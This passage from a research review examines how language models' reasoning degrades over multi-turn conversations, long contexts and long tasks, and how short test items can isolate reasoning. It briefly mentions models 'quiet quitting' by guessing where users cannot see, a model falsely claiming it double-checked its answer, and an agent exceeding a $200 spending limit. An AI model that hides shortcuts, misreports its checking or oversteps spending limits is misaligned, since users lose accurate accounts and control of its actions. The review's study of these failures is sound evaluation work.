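| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
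| One piece per turn, then a final message with every piece | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model would get in a new conversation. Laban and colleagues add in the 2026 version of their paper that this message also tells the model its earlier solutions were wrong. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower, than when the same pieces came in a single message with nothing before it. The earlier conversation must have caused the difference, most likely through the model's own earlier attempts. The conversation's length is an unlikely cause, because these tasks typically took fewer than 8,000 tokens, and GPT-4o lost little accuracy when other researchers put 30,000 spaces into its input.

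A more direct test is to delete those attempts and keep the user's messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares real conversations with and without the model's past responses. It finds that models rely too much on these responses, so that errors and even quirks of style spread to later turns, which the paper calls context pollution. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations*, deleting every assistant message works surprisingly well in conversation but not when the model uses tools, because those messages may contain the only record of the results of its actions.

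*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the problem to miscommunication. The simulated users never object when a model assumes something they didn't mean, and the paper reports substantial gains when a second model spells out the user's likely intention first. Miscommunication may well explain why models guess wrong, but it doesn't fully explain why they still do badly after a final message has stated every requirement.

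### One cause or two

Self-conditioning and the failures in conversation both involve a model giving too much weight to its own earlier output, but several findings suggest they are different effects.

In the running sum, the model has no reason at turn 100 to use a wrong total from turn 40, so old mistakes can do harm only as examples of how the assistant behaves. In the snowball problem, the content of the early answer can itself cause harm, because a model that builds on "three hours" will go wrong even if it doesn't tend to imitate mistakes in general.

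The number of pieces the instructions are split into also matters less than self-conditioning would suggest. When Laban and colleagues split the same instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did much worse with two, and splitting them further made comparatively little difference. One wrong assumption seems to be enough to cause the decline. In the running-sum task, by contrast, injecting more errors did more harm.

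Dividing a task doesn't always hurt performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document equally well whether they received it whole or two sentences at a time. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, so the models never had to abandon what they had written.

The results seem to differ most clearly for reasoning models. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3, but OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 36% and 39% of their scores in divided conversations, about the same as other models. Laban and colleagues found that these two models wrote answers about a third longer than the others did, and that longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. But the experiments used different models and kept different material from earlier turns. Qwen3's context included only its earlier totals, while o3's included its own explanations and programs, which give a model much more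 to rely on.

Two partly separate causes, imitation of earlier mistakes and reliance on particular assumptions, fit these results better than a single cause. A direct test would use a conversation in which the task is divided across several messages, keep the user's messages, and replace the model's early attempts with equally long wrong answers to unrelated problems. If accuracy fell as far as it does with the model's own attempts, imitation would be enough to explain the loss, but if accuracy recovered, reliance on particular assumptions would be the better explanation.

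## How the amount of reasoning affects accuracy and consistency

Reasoning before each answer stopped Qwen3 models from imitating their own earlier mistakes, but two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether more reasoning improves results in general. In one, models reasoned less when a problem came with other text, and they got more answers wrong. In the other, the longer models reasoned, the less consistent their mistakes were from one attempt to the next.

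### The same problem in different surroundings

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems in four ways: alone; after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays; as the second question in a conversation that began with an unrelated one; and in a single message with another problem to solve. The problems came from IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The models could write up to 80,000 tokens, which was nearly always enough.

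The table gives accuracy on GPQA Diamond for three of the models, with the average number of reasoning tokens per problem in brackets.

| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second turn | Paired with another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% (12,927) | 89.6% (10,922) | 88.7% (3,334) | 89.4% (7,918) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% (12,364) | 82.1% (6,939) | 83.8% (4,722) | 83.6% (7,279) |
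| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% (10,762) | 57.6% (3,711) | 72.5% (4,476) | 64.0% (7,466) |

Gemini's reasoning shrank by 74% in the second turn, the largest reduction in the study, but its accuracy fell by less than a point. Most of the reasoning it wrote when it was given these questions alone was evidently unnecessary. However, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less reasoning after Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

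On the Olympiad problems, the Shakespeare text lowered every model's accuracy, and the models that shortened their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy. Reasoning length and accuracy fell by 51% and 9.8 points for gpt-oss-120b, 43% and 6.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 32% and 5.7 points for Gemma 4 31B, 21% and 4.0 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, and 14% and 2.5 points for Gemini. The shorter reasoning may have lowered accuracy, but the long input could also have caused both declines separately. In the second turn, Kimi wrote slightly more than it did for the problem alone and still lost two points.

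Results from the paired problems are harder to interpret because the model has more to do. Qwen3.5-27B's total reasoning rose from 29,000 tokens for one Olympiad problem to about 40,000 for two. In an extra programming test, gpt-oss-120b solved 89% of problems when given one at a time. In pairs, it solved 86% of the second problems but only 51% of the first, which seems to reflect trouble delivering two programs in one reply more than too little reasoning.

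When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare's plays with mathematical lemmas and their proofs, the two models they tested wrote about as little as before and scored about the same. Adding a few hundred tokens of text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on MATH-500, a set of easier mathematics problems, and longer additions halved it. In 50 runs on each of 30 Olympiad problems, accuracy fell mainly on those of medium and high difficulty.

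### The missing checks

When given only a MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 3,421 tokens and first stated a possible answer after 797. When other text preceded the problem, it averaged 2,375 tokens and reached its first answer after 698. About nine tenths of the reduction came after the first answer, when the model normally checks its work.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the added text itself makes a model stop reasoning. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written with other material in its context, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of text in front of the same reasoning. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 11% of the continuations with no added text and 5% with 16,000 added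 tokens.

This is the study's clearest evidence of cause, because the reasoning up to the cut was identical and only the text before it changed. The evidence is weaker for other models. When Gemma 4 31B continued reasoning it had written after a long text, it finished 16.1% of the time whether or not that text was still there. An earlier turn of conversation raised the rate to 32.9%.

Added text also seems to make a model more confident. Rodionov and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-32B near the end of its reasoning and asked it to rate how likely its partial solution was to be correct. When the model had written its reasoning after a long text, it gave the highest rating 41% of the time with that text removed and 85% of the time with 16,000 tokens of the text left in place. The model may stop checking because it is too confident, but the experiment doesn't show that the confidence comes first.

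### Attempts to restore the reasoning

If missing checks cause the lost accuracy, restoring them should recover it. Rodionov and colleagues took the reasoning two models wrote for the Olympiad problems placed after Shakespeare text and added "Wait, let's check everything again."

| Olympiad accuracy | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| After Shakespeare | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Forced check, Shakespeare still there | 68.3% | 68.5% |
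| Forced check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Problem alone | 72.7% | 74.5% |

With the Shakespeare text removed, the check recovered most of the accuracy Gemma had lost but only about a fifth of what Qwen had lost. Qwen's gains amount to about three and six more problems solved out of 400, so they could easily be due to chance. Both models checked for longer and did better without the plays, which suggests that added text makes checks less effective as well as less frequent.

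A prompt that demanded the greatest possible effort helped little. With it, gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more reasoning both when the problem followed Shakespeare's plays and when it appeared alone, so the plays still halved the length of its reasoning. Its accuracy after the plays fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. Gemma's accuracy rose by 3.9 points and Qwen's by 2.7, although Qwen wrote slightly less than it had without the prompt.

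Rodionov and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, on examples that began with irrelevant text or conversation. This restored the length of its reasoning but not its accuracy. After training, it wrote about 2,800 tokens per MATH-500 problem with or without 32,000 added tokens. Adding Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before training, and adding earlier conversation lowered it by 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 before. Shorter reasoning therefore seems to explain only a small part of this model's loss. This fits the finding by Du and colleagues that added text also harms models with no trained reasoning to shorten.

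### When the problem itself gets bigger

Models may also cut their reasoning short because a problem is large. In *RELIC* (2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues gave eight models a grammar, a list of rules for building strings of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce a particular string. Suppose S becomes A B, A becomes C D, and B, C and D become "blue", "red" and "green". The grammar can then produce "red green blue" but not "green red blue". With hundreds of rules, a solver must consider many ways of dividing the string. The work required by the standard method grows with the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight.

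OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 70% where guessing would score 50%. Every model fell to about chance on the largest grammars, which had up to 500 rules. As the strings got longer, the OpenAI models wrote more at first, but their output peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length and then declined.

Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the reasoning that the GPT-4.1 models wrote out. On short strings the models mostly applied the rules, but on longer ones they increasingly guessed from features such as the string's length. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting" when the user can't see it, and they infer that it happens in o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI hides. Token counts can show that these two models didn't write out the full method, but not what they did instead. All eight models date from early 2025 or earlier, but much newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude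 Opus 4.7, also wrote far too little to check the deepest proofs in the Prolog benchmark.

None of this shows that the models would have succeeded if they had written more. Yu and colleagues largely fixed the retrieval failures by prompting for more reasoning steps, which is some evidence that more steps can help. They criticise earlier long-context tests for treating such tasks as questions to answer directly. However, their prompts also guided the models through the tasks, so this guidance may have helped as well as the number of steps.

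### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Accuracy doesn't tell us whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same question repeatedly and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

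error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Suppose two models each answer ten four-option questions many times, and both are right half the time. Model A always gets the same five questions right, and on each of the others it always chooses the same wrong option. Model B gets every question right on half of its attempts and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other three options.

We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error as the squared distance from the correct answer. A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2. Model A's average error is 2 on five questions and 0 on the rest, for a total of 10. Model B's average error is 1 on each of ten questions, which also totals 10. B's average answer to a question is ½ for the correct option and ⅙ for each wrong one. Its squared bias on each question is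 therefore (½)² + 3 × (⅙)² = ⅓, and the remaining ⅔ of its average error of 1 is variance.

| | Accuracy | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Model B | 50% | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 67% |

The difference determines whether majority voting helps. Taking the most common answer from thirty attempts at each question would make Model B right nearly every time but would not help Model A.

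Error-incoherence is different from a loss of task coherence. If an agent drifts from its $200 limit and buys the same $240 headphones on every attempt, it has lost task coherence, but its error-incoherence is zero.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Their tasks included GPQA, MMLU, questions about how a model would react to being disconnected, and fixing the bugs reported in SWE-bench Verified. For the bug fixes, they compared which software tests each attempt passed. Their main results use a logarithmic measure of error instead of squared distance, but the two measures gave similar patterns.

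The first analysis sorted the questions by how much models reasoned about them or, for the bug reports, by how many actions the models took. Error-incoherence rose throughout as the amount of reasoning or number of actions increased. But models were also wrong most often on the questions that took the most reasoning, so the difficulty of the questions could explain the rise.

They then split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median for that question. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer attempts had considerably higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. The shorter attempts behaved more like Model A and the longer ones more like Model B. Since both groups contained the same questions, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the difference in error-incoherence.

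Hägele and colleagues also raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets users control how much a model reasons. Accuracy on GPQA improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning by itself made errors less consistent, error-incoherence should have risen.

Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence much more. With 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For Model B, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance from 6.7 to 1.7 and the total error from 10 to 5, which lowers error-incoherence to 33%. An agent can't easily average several attempts when its actions can't be undone.

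Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. The analysis assumes the answer keys are correct, but mistakes in them could contribute to this difference. When a key is wrong, a model that always answers correctly looks consistently wrong. This matters most for strong models on easy questions, where they make few other errors.

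### Objections and a reply

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong contributor RobertM objects that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure the size of the error. A model could be highly "incoherent" while almost always doing what it intends, if its error is tiny but nearly all variance. For example, on questions with two options, error-incoherence measured by squared distance equals accuracy if the model is equally accurate on all of them, so a model with 99% accuracy would have 99% error-incoherence.

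RobertM also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent, and rejects the paper's forecast that advanced AI will fail more by accident than by pursuing the wrong goal. He accepts that the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence rises with task length.

A researcher on the paper replied that the word "coherence" had caused much confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for advanced AI. The researcher said the team had measured consistency between attempts, but not whether the errors within a single transcript resemble one another. A later version of the paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

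Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He argues that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in its main comparison, and that the link with task length is "extremely robust". The two settings are weak evidence about large language models. In one, fifteen people produced or ranked a list of machines, organisms, people and institutions. In the other, toy models with at most five million weights imitated a simple mathematical procedure. The link with task length has much better support, but it doesn't show that length causes incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* makes a similar point about the experiment that grouped questions by reasoning length, and says the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct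 failure modes* adds that inconsistent errors can have several causes, each with its own remedy.

### Why the two findings can both be true

Rodionov and colleagues measured how often models were right, while error-incoherence measures only how much of a model's error is inconsistent. More reasoning could therefore make a model more accurate while making its remaining mistakes less consistent.

Rodionov and colleagues kept the problem the same and changed the context around it, so they can conclude that the context shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy. They can't conclude that shorter reasoning caused the drop in accuracy, because they didn't vary the length of the reasoning separately. Gemini's reasoning shrank by three quarters with almost no loss of accuracy, while Olmo became less accurate even though its reasoning didn't get shorter.

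Hägele and colleagues mostly compared questions and attempts without controlling how long the model reasoned. Even among attempts at the same question, a model that has reached a dead end or found two plausible answers is likely to write more, and its final answer is harder to predict. In that case, the long reasoning would be a sign of trouble rather than its cause, and cutting it short wouldn't make the model more consistent. The budget experiment supports this reading only modestly, because the effect was small and developers don't publish how the budget setting works.

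Rodionov and colleagues collected 50 runs per problem, which could provide a better test, but they report only the accuracy of those runs. Added text, such as Shakespeare, makes the models' reasoning shorter and problems harder to solve. If longer reasoning itself makes errors inconsistent, the added text should make the models' mistakes more consistent, but if difficulty is responsible, it should make them less consistent.

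## Why short test items are used to isolate reasoning

Rodionov and colleagues couldn't show that shorter reasoning caused the extra mistakes in their experiment, because adding text changes several things at once. A short test item avoids much of this problem by leaving out nearly everything except the reasoning.

### The argument for short probes

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

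1. To succeed at a long task, a model needs retrieval, execution, reasoning (working out what follows from the facts) and persistence (keeping at the task until it is finished).
2. A low score on the task doesn't show which of these failed.
3. On a short item, retrieval, execution and persistence rarely fail.
4. So when a model fails a short item, its reasoning is the likely cause.

Suppose a long task has four parts, one of which is reasoning. The parts fail independently, and a failure in any of them fails the task. A model that succeeds at each part 90% of the time completes 66% of its tasks. A model that succeeds at the reasoning only 68% of the time, but at each of the other three parts 99% of the time, also completes 66%. Their scores on the long task therefore don't show which model reasons better. On short items where the other three parts almost always succeed, the first model would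 score about 90% and the second about 68%.

Psychologists would treat this as a question of construct validity, or how well a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 61% of these targeted an ability made up of several others, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately. Their percentages are approximate because reviewers who classified the same papers agreed only moderately.

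They use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Its problems require reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic, so a model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong for a multiplication error. They suggest accepting an expression such as (20 − 8) × 5 as the answer and having a program evaluate it. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want more clarity from people who treat its scores as evidence about logical reasoning in general.

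Researchers can sometimes tell why a model scored low on a long task by reading the transcript, as when an agent with a $200 limit buys headphones for $240. But some developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer. In the Prolog benchmark, most of GPT-5.5's correct "unprovable" answers at the greatest depth did not include the correct reason.

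### How short items can mislead

The weakest premise in the case for short items is that models are nearly perfect at everything the items require except reasoning. Infants of six to nine months will look towards an object that someone names but can't yet say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Developmental psychologists call such extra requirements task demands, and *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found that they affect language models too.

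In one comparison, models either had to write the answer to a problem or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In another, researchers either asked a model which word was likely to come next or read off the probability it assigned to the right word. Models did better with the second, less demanding method in each comparison, and the improvement was largest for small models and those with less training. The same short item can therefore be a purer test of reasoning for a strong model than for a weak one, in which case comparing their scores would exaggerate the difference in reasoning.

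Reducing a test's demands is different from making the problem easier. Hu and Frank point out that larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the sums into stories changes its demands even if the arithmetic stays the same. Designers also can't rely on their own sense of what is trivial. In a dispute described in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Webb and colleagues argued that some analogy problems also required counting, so failing them was poor evidence that a model couldn't draw analogies.

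A model can also fail because a problem resembles a familiar one. In one problem that Hu and Frank used, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 is a tempting answer. If we change the problem so that the chair costs $10, the coat costs $3. But a model trained on many versions of the original might still answer $1.50, because it matches the problem to the original and misses the change in wording.

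Models can also pass without reasoning, by guessing, remembering the answer from training, or using a pattern in the items. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on newly written questions in the style of GSM8K than on the originals, probably because the originals were in their training data. *PrologMCP* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy on logic problems containing negation rose as the problems got deeper, while its accuracy on those without negation fell. More steps should make a deduction harder, so the rise suggests that the model relied partly on surface patterns. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that we need to control for such shortcuts before taking a high score as proof of ability, and for task demands before taking a low score as proof of its absence.

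Even an item that a program has verified can be faulty. *X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a puck of 0.691 kg slides at 3 metres per second into a stationary puck of 1 kg and bounces back at the same speed. The task is to find the impulse on each puck, which is its change in momentum. The two impulses must be equal and opposite, but GPT-5 answered −4.146 for the first puck and 2.073 for the second, which is half the correct size. When Gao and colleagues split the problem into twelve small questions, the older GPT-4o answered all of them correctly.

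They interpret this as a failure to combine intermediate results using conservation of momentum. That may be right, but the twelve questions also supplied the plan, and the two results come from different models. The collision described is also impossible, because it would raise the pucks' kinetic energy from 3.1 to 11.7 joules and the problem includes no source for the added energy. The automatic checks covered momentum but evidently not energy. A program can confirm that an answer follows from the equations its designer wrote, but not that those equations describe a physically possible event.

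### One item built in full

A good design rules out as many of these alternatives as it can. The following item adapts the halve-or-triple rule:

> To update a number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 7 if it is odd. Tal's number is Orin's after one update. Sula's is Bex's after one update. Wim's number is 58. Pim's is Sula's after one update. Orin's is Wim's after one update. Bex's is Tal's after one update. What is Pim's number?

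The model has to work out the order (Wim, Orin, Tal, Bex, Sula, Pim) and then update the number 58 five times, which gives 29, 94, 47, 148 and 74. The text is about a hundred tokens long, and the solution needs every sentence, so retrieval should be easy.

The depth is five updates, because the choice between halving and tripling prevents a model from combining steps in pairs. The program that generates the items should discard any chain that returns to an earlier number, because a model that detected the loop could skip the remaining steps. For example, the halving and tripling rule turns 7 into 28, then 14, then 7 again.

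For each item, the program picks new names, a new starting number and a new odd number to add. Adding 7, for example, instead of the usual 1 makes it less likely that the model has seen the sequence before. The answer can be any number in a large range, so a blind guess will rarely be right. The designer should still check how often the most common answer occurs, because a model could get that score by always giving that answer. A program can check answers exactly, and some wrong answers suggest what caused the error.

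| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 74 | Correct |
| 148 | Stopped one update early |
| 11 | Added 1, as in the famous version of the rule |
| 2,349 | Tripled the odd numbers but never added 7 |

The most important control uses the same text with a question about Orin's number, which takes only one update. Because the wording and answer format are the same, if a model nearly always gets Orin's number right but often gets Pim's wrong, the extra steps are causing the errors. The designer can also change Wim's number to 29, 94, 47 and 148 in turn to cover each of the five updates. If the model gets 99% of the single updates right, it should get about 95% of the five-update questions right. A score of 80% would mean that combining the steps causes errors beyond the occasional slip in arithmetic.

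Another control puts the sentences in order, starting with Wim. A model that solves this version but not the shuffled one can carry out the updates but has trouble finding their order, which takes a small amount of planning. Finally, the designer should word the problem in several ways. If a model solves it when the rule appears as a list but not as a sentence, its failures come partly from trouble with reading.

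The test conditions also matter. If the model isn't allowed to write out its working, the item measures how much it can compute before its first word, which is a different ability. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) discards problems with no solution, accepts every valid answer when there are several, and excludes any problem whose shortest solution wouldn't fit within the model's output limit. These checks would have prevented both faults Lawsen found in *The Illusion of Thinking*.

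Srivastava and colleagues also generate each problem from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities, and calculate that the chance of an exact copy in the training data is below one in a thousand. This is weaker protection than it sounds. The item above has 48,510 numerical versions if the starting number ranges from 10 to 999 and the number added is odd and between 3 and 99. Choosing six names from a list of a hundred raises the total above 10¹⁶ without adding new arithmetic. More importantly, a developer could train a model on a million problems of the same type without copying a single test item. Generated values prevent a model from remembering the answer but don't show that its skill extends beyond this kind of problem.

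Generating items also lets anyone make a fresh test of the same difficulty. In *ReCogLab*, Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) checked this with a program that writes problems about relationships, such as who is older than whom. For each of eight settings, they generated 30 tests of 200 questions and gave them to three models. Scores on tests with the same settings were similar. The program also controls the size of the problem separately from the amount of filler, so researchers can test whether a model failed to recall the facts or to reason about them.

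### How many items a comparison needs

Differences between strong models on short items can be tiny. Suppose we want to distinguish a model with a step accuracy of 99% from one with 99.5%. We accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The software library *evalci* (2026) answers this kind of question with a standard approximation for comparing two proportions, one common form of which is

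n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of items per model, p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen 5% and 80%. For one-step items, n is about 4,700. We can also use chains of dependent steps and score only the final answer, which turns the success rates into 0.99 and 0.995 raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Steps per item | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.5% per step | Items per model | Total steps per model |
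|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 90.5% | 246 | 4,900 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 64 | 6,400 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 36.7% | 50 | 10,000 |

Over a hundred steps, a half-point difference in accuracy per step becomes a 24-point difference in final-answer accuracy, so 64 chains are enough to detect it. But those chains contain 6,400 steps, about a third more than the one-step test. When only the final answer is scored, the steps after a model's first mistake add no information. Long chains therefore need far fewer items, but neither method saves much work.

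Short items let researchers see which kind of step a model got wrong, such as tripling or halving, which they usually can't tell from a wrong number at the end of a hundred steps. Each item also starts in a new context, so mistakes on earlier items can't affect it.

The table assumes that step accuracy stays constant. Suppose instead that a model's accuracy falls steadily from 99.5% at the first step to 98.5% at the hundredth. It would complete about 37% of 100-step chains, the same as a model with a constant 99% accuracy, but it would score 99.5% on one-step items. We could detect the decline only by comparing the two results and seeing that the model completed fewer chains than its one-step score predicted.

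The number of items needed also depends on how easy the answers are to guess. If the questions were true-or-false and the models guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, their scores would be 99.5% and 99.75%, and each model would have to be tested on about 9,400 one-step items.

Giving both models the same items can reduce the number of items needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes some of the noise caused by picking easy or hard questions. In the best case, where the weaker model also misses every item the stronger one misses, about 1,600 one-step items would be enough. Pairing doesn't help if the models' slips are unrelated, as they may well be in simple arithmetic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers to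 the same question. Repeating each question reduces only the noise in the answers, so asking 100 questions 47 times each can't replace asking 4,700 different ones.

Reworded versions of an item create a related problem because a model that fails one version will often fail the others, so the versions should be analyzed as a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. Treating related items as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in a result. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated that way. Such a test would need nine times as many questions to reach the precision implied by the smaller error. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used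 statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

### What isolated items miss

Short tests can give a false picture of progress. When a model's step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, its one-step score barely changes, but its horizon length (the number of steps it can complete at a given success rate) doubles. Sinha and colleagues therefore warn against judging progress by short tests alone.

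This objection applies more to tests with few steps than to tests with little text. The question "apply the rule a hundred times" is as short as "apply the rule twice", and the two models would score 37% and 61% on the hundred-step version. Reporting error rates instead of accuracy also helps, because a fall from 1% to 0.5% is easy to see as a halving, provided the test has enough items to measure it. However, a model that writes out a hundred steps adds well over a thousand tokens of working to its context, so the item doesn't stay short, and an early slip could make later ones more likely.

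Self-conditioning is a harder objection to answer, because an isolated item contains none of the model's own earlier mistakes. A model could get every short item right and still deteriorate badly during a long run. Improving the wording, depth or sample size can't fix this.

A long test can also isolate one ability, as Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task shows. They acknowledge that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which involve many possible actions and often more than one good plan.

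### Crossing length with depth

The best reply to both objections is to keep the short test and add three other conditions. A two-by-two design tests every model on shallow and deep problems, each in a short and a long context. In an invented example, three models each get 60% of the deep problems right in a long context, so a test with only that condition would rank them equal.

| Invented model | Shallow, short context | Shallow, long context | Deep, short context | Deep, long context |
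|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98% | 97% | 61% | 60% |
| Q | 98% | 63% | 95% | 60% |
| R | 98% | 95% | 94% | 60% |

Model P has trouble with deep problems, which take many reasoning steps, but the length of the text hardly matters. Model Q has trouble with long text, even on problems that need almost no reasoning. Model R copes well with either many steps or long text, but not with both together. The interaction measures this combined effect as the loss from length on deep problems minus the loss from length on shallow ones. It is 0 points for P (1 − 1), 0 for Q (35 − 35) and 31 for R (34 − 3).

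A short probe by itself would detect only P's weakness, because Q and R would pass it and then fail in long tasks. R may show its pattern because it loses track of intermediate results among so much other text, or because it cuts its reasoning short when the context is long. The interaction doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that neither the steps nor the text alone can explain the failures.

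The comparison measures different things depending on what fills the long context. Rodionov and colleagues labelled the Shakespeare text "Old data" and marked where it ended, so models could easily recognise it as irrelevant. This makes it an easy test of length, since in real work the unneeded text often resembles the text that matters. To detect self-conditioning, we could instead fill the context with earlier items and the model's answers, and compare a record of correct answers with an equally long record of wrong ones. Each new item would come with its own starting number, so earlier errors could reduce accuracy only by serving as examples. This would apply the method of Sinha and colleagues' injected-error experiment to shallow and deep problems separately. It would still not test persistence, because the model would have to answer only one new question.

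Real interactions are harder to interpret than R's. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, longer programs lowered the four open models' scores by an average of 13.6 points on questions of depth 0 and 20.5 points on questions of depth 4. The difference of about 7 points is the interaction between program length and question depth.

But the odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of about 19 at depth 0 and only about 13 at depth 4, so on that measure length did more harm to the shallow questions. The two measures give different results because scores close to 100% leave little room for differences in percentage points. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, and be cautious about any interaction that appears on only one measure. Chance might also account for the 7 points, since each score for the longer programs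 is based on only 100 questions.

The evidence from real documents is also unclear. *Beyond Context Length* found that greater length lowered scores on deep questions by 0.66 points more than on shallow ones, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero, running from 1.43 points more to 0.10 points less. It recommends experiments that change the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and the reasoning the same.

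Such experiments need to be large because an interaction combines the random error of four scores instead of two. If all four scores are around 80%, detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 2,000 items, with 500 in each condition. Detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions takes about 500 items in total. Using the same problems in both contexts may reduce the number of items needed for an interaction, because part of the variation in difficulty then cancels out.

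## What short test items have found

The most informative studies with short items compare almost identical problems. Researchers change the numbers in a problem, remove whatever made it hard, add conditions, or forbid the model to write out its working, and measure how each change affects the score.

### The same problem with different numbers

In the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the task is to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is her brother's sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues released the problem in May 2024 and describe their tests in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026).

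The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces a model's wrong answer to a question about how many sisters Alice's brother has, given that Alice has four sisters and one brother. The model counted Alice's sisters but not Alice herself, so it answered four instead of five. The response also included a claim that the logic had been double-checked.

Nezhurina and colleagues wrote four versions of the problem that differed only in the numbers, and tested each model at least 30 times on every version. GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another. It averaged 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3 Opus, and most other models scored well below 40%. A tester who used only one version could have concluded that GPT-4 could solve the problem reliably or that it couldn't solve it. On the versions that models usually failed, their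 answers clustered on particular wrong numbers, so a majority vote among several attempts would not have helped.

Three control questions began with the same sentence about Alice. One asked how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question and needs the same addition. Models that almost never solved the original did well on all three controls. This is good evidence that they could read the sentence, count Alice as a girl and add one, but did not reliably work out that the brother's sisters include Alice.

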